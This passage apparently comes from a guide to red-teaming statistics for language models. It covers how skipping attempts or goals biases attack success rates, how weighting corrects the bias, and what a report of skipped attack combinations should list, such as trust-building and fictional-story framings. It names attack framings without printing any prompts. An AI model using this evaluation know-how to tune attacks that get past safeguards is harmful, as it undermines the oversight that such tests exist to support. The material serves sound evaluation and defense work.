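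This matters most when someone compares two models or two attackers. If a team tested last year's model without skipping known failures and this year's model with skipping, the new model could look less safe even if both were equally safe. Skipping known successes, as Capital One's blocklist does, has the opposite effect.

This distortion doesn't affect ASR per goal if the team skips only attempts that would have failed and keeps all its goals. Dropping goals can still inflate the rate. If attacks succeed on 20 of 50 goals, leaving out ten hopeless goals raises it from 40% to 50%.

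Counting the skipped attempts as failures would bring the rate back to 10%, but this assumes that the team was right to skip them. Without that assumption, the rate over all 300 attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 43%, depending on how many of the 100 skipped attempts would have succeeded. Earlier tests can narrow the range. If they indicate that the skipped attempts had an average success rate of no more than 5%, at most about five would have succeeded, and the overall rate would be at most about 12%.

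When a program lowers an option's priority without banning it, the team can correct the success rate by weighting. A method from survey sampling, the Horvitz-Thompson correction, gives more weight to observations that were less likely to enter the sample. Suppose a program chooses framing A with probability 0.8 and framing B with probability 0.2, and the team wants to know the rate with equal shares:

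| Framing | Attempts | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 48 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 300 | 51 | | 37.5 |

The raw rate is 51/300, or 17%. The weighted rate is 37.5/300, or 12.5%, which is the average of A's 20% and B's 5%. Weighting requires the program to log the probability of each choice at the time it is made. It doesn't work for banned options, because an option with zero probability produces no observations to weight.

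### What to report about skipped tests

A team that skips tests should list them beside its results. Anyone reading the results needs to know which combinations it skipped, why, how many tries it made first, which judge decided that those tries had failed, and which version of the target it tested. Here is what such a list might look like for the 2,400 combinations:

| Skipped | Combinations | Reason | Tries before skipping | Judge | Target version |
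|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-building framing in one turn | 60 | Needs several turns | 0 | None | Any |
| Fictional story in Portuguese | 50 | Every attempt failed | 29 | Rubric-based model; a person read all 29 responses | Version 2, June |
| All prompts on one topic | 240 | Outside the team's legal permission | 0 | None | Any |

The reason is especially important because these entries justify very different conclusions. The 29 failures are some evidence that the target resists fictional stories in Portuguese. The entry for the excluded topic is no evidence about the target, but a reader who saw only "no successes" might take it for a good result. The list should also include the attacker's version.

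The number of tries should include only prompts that reached the target. If the attacker refused to write 20 of the 29 prompts and the other nine failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 28% instead of 10%.

The three rules overlap, so they remove 339 combinations rather than 350, leaving 2,061. A team that tried 300 of these could report its coverage of inputs as 14.6% of the combinations it allowed or 12.5% of the whole space. Both figures are correct, but only the second stays comparable when the team changes its list of bans.
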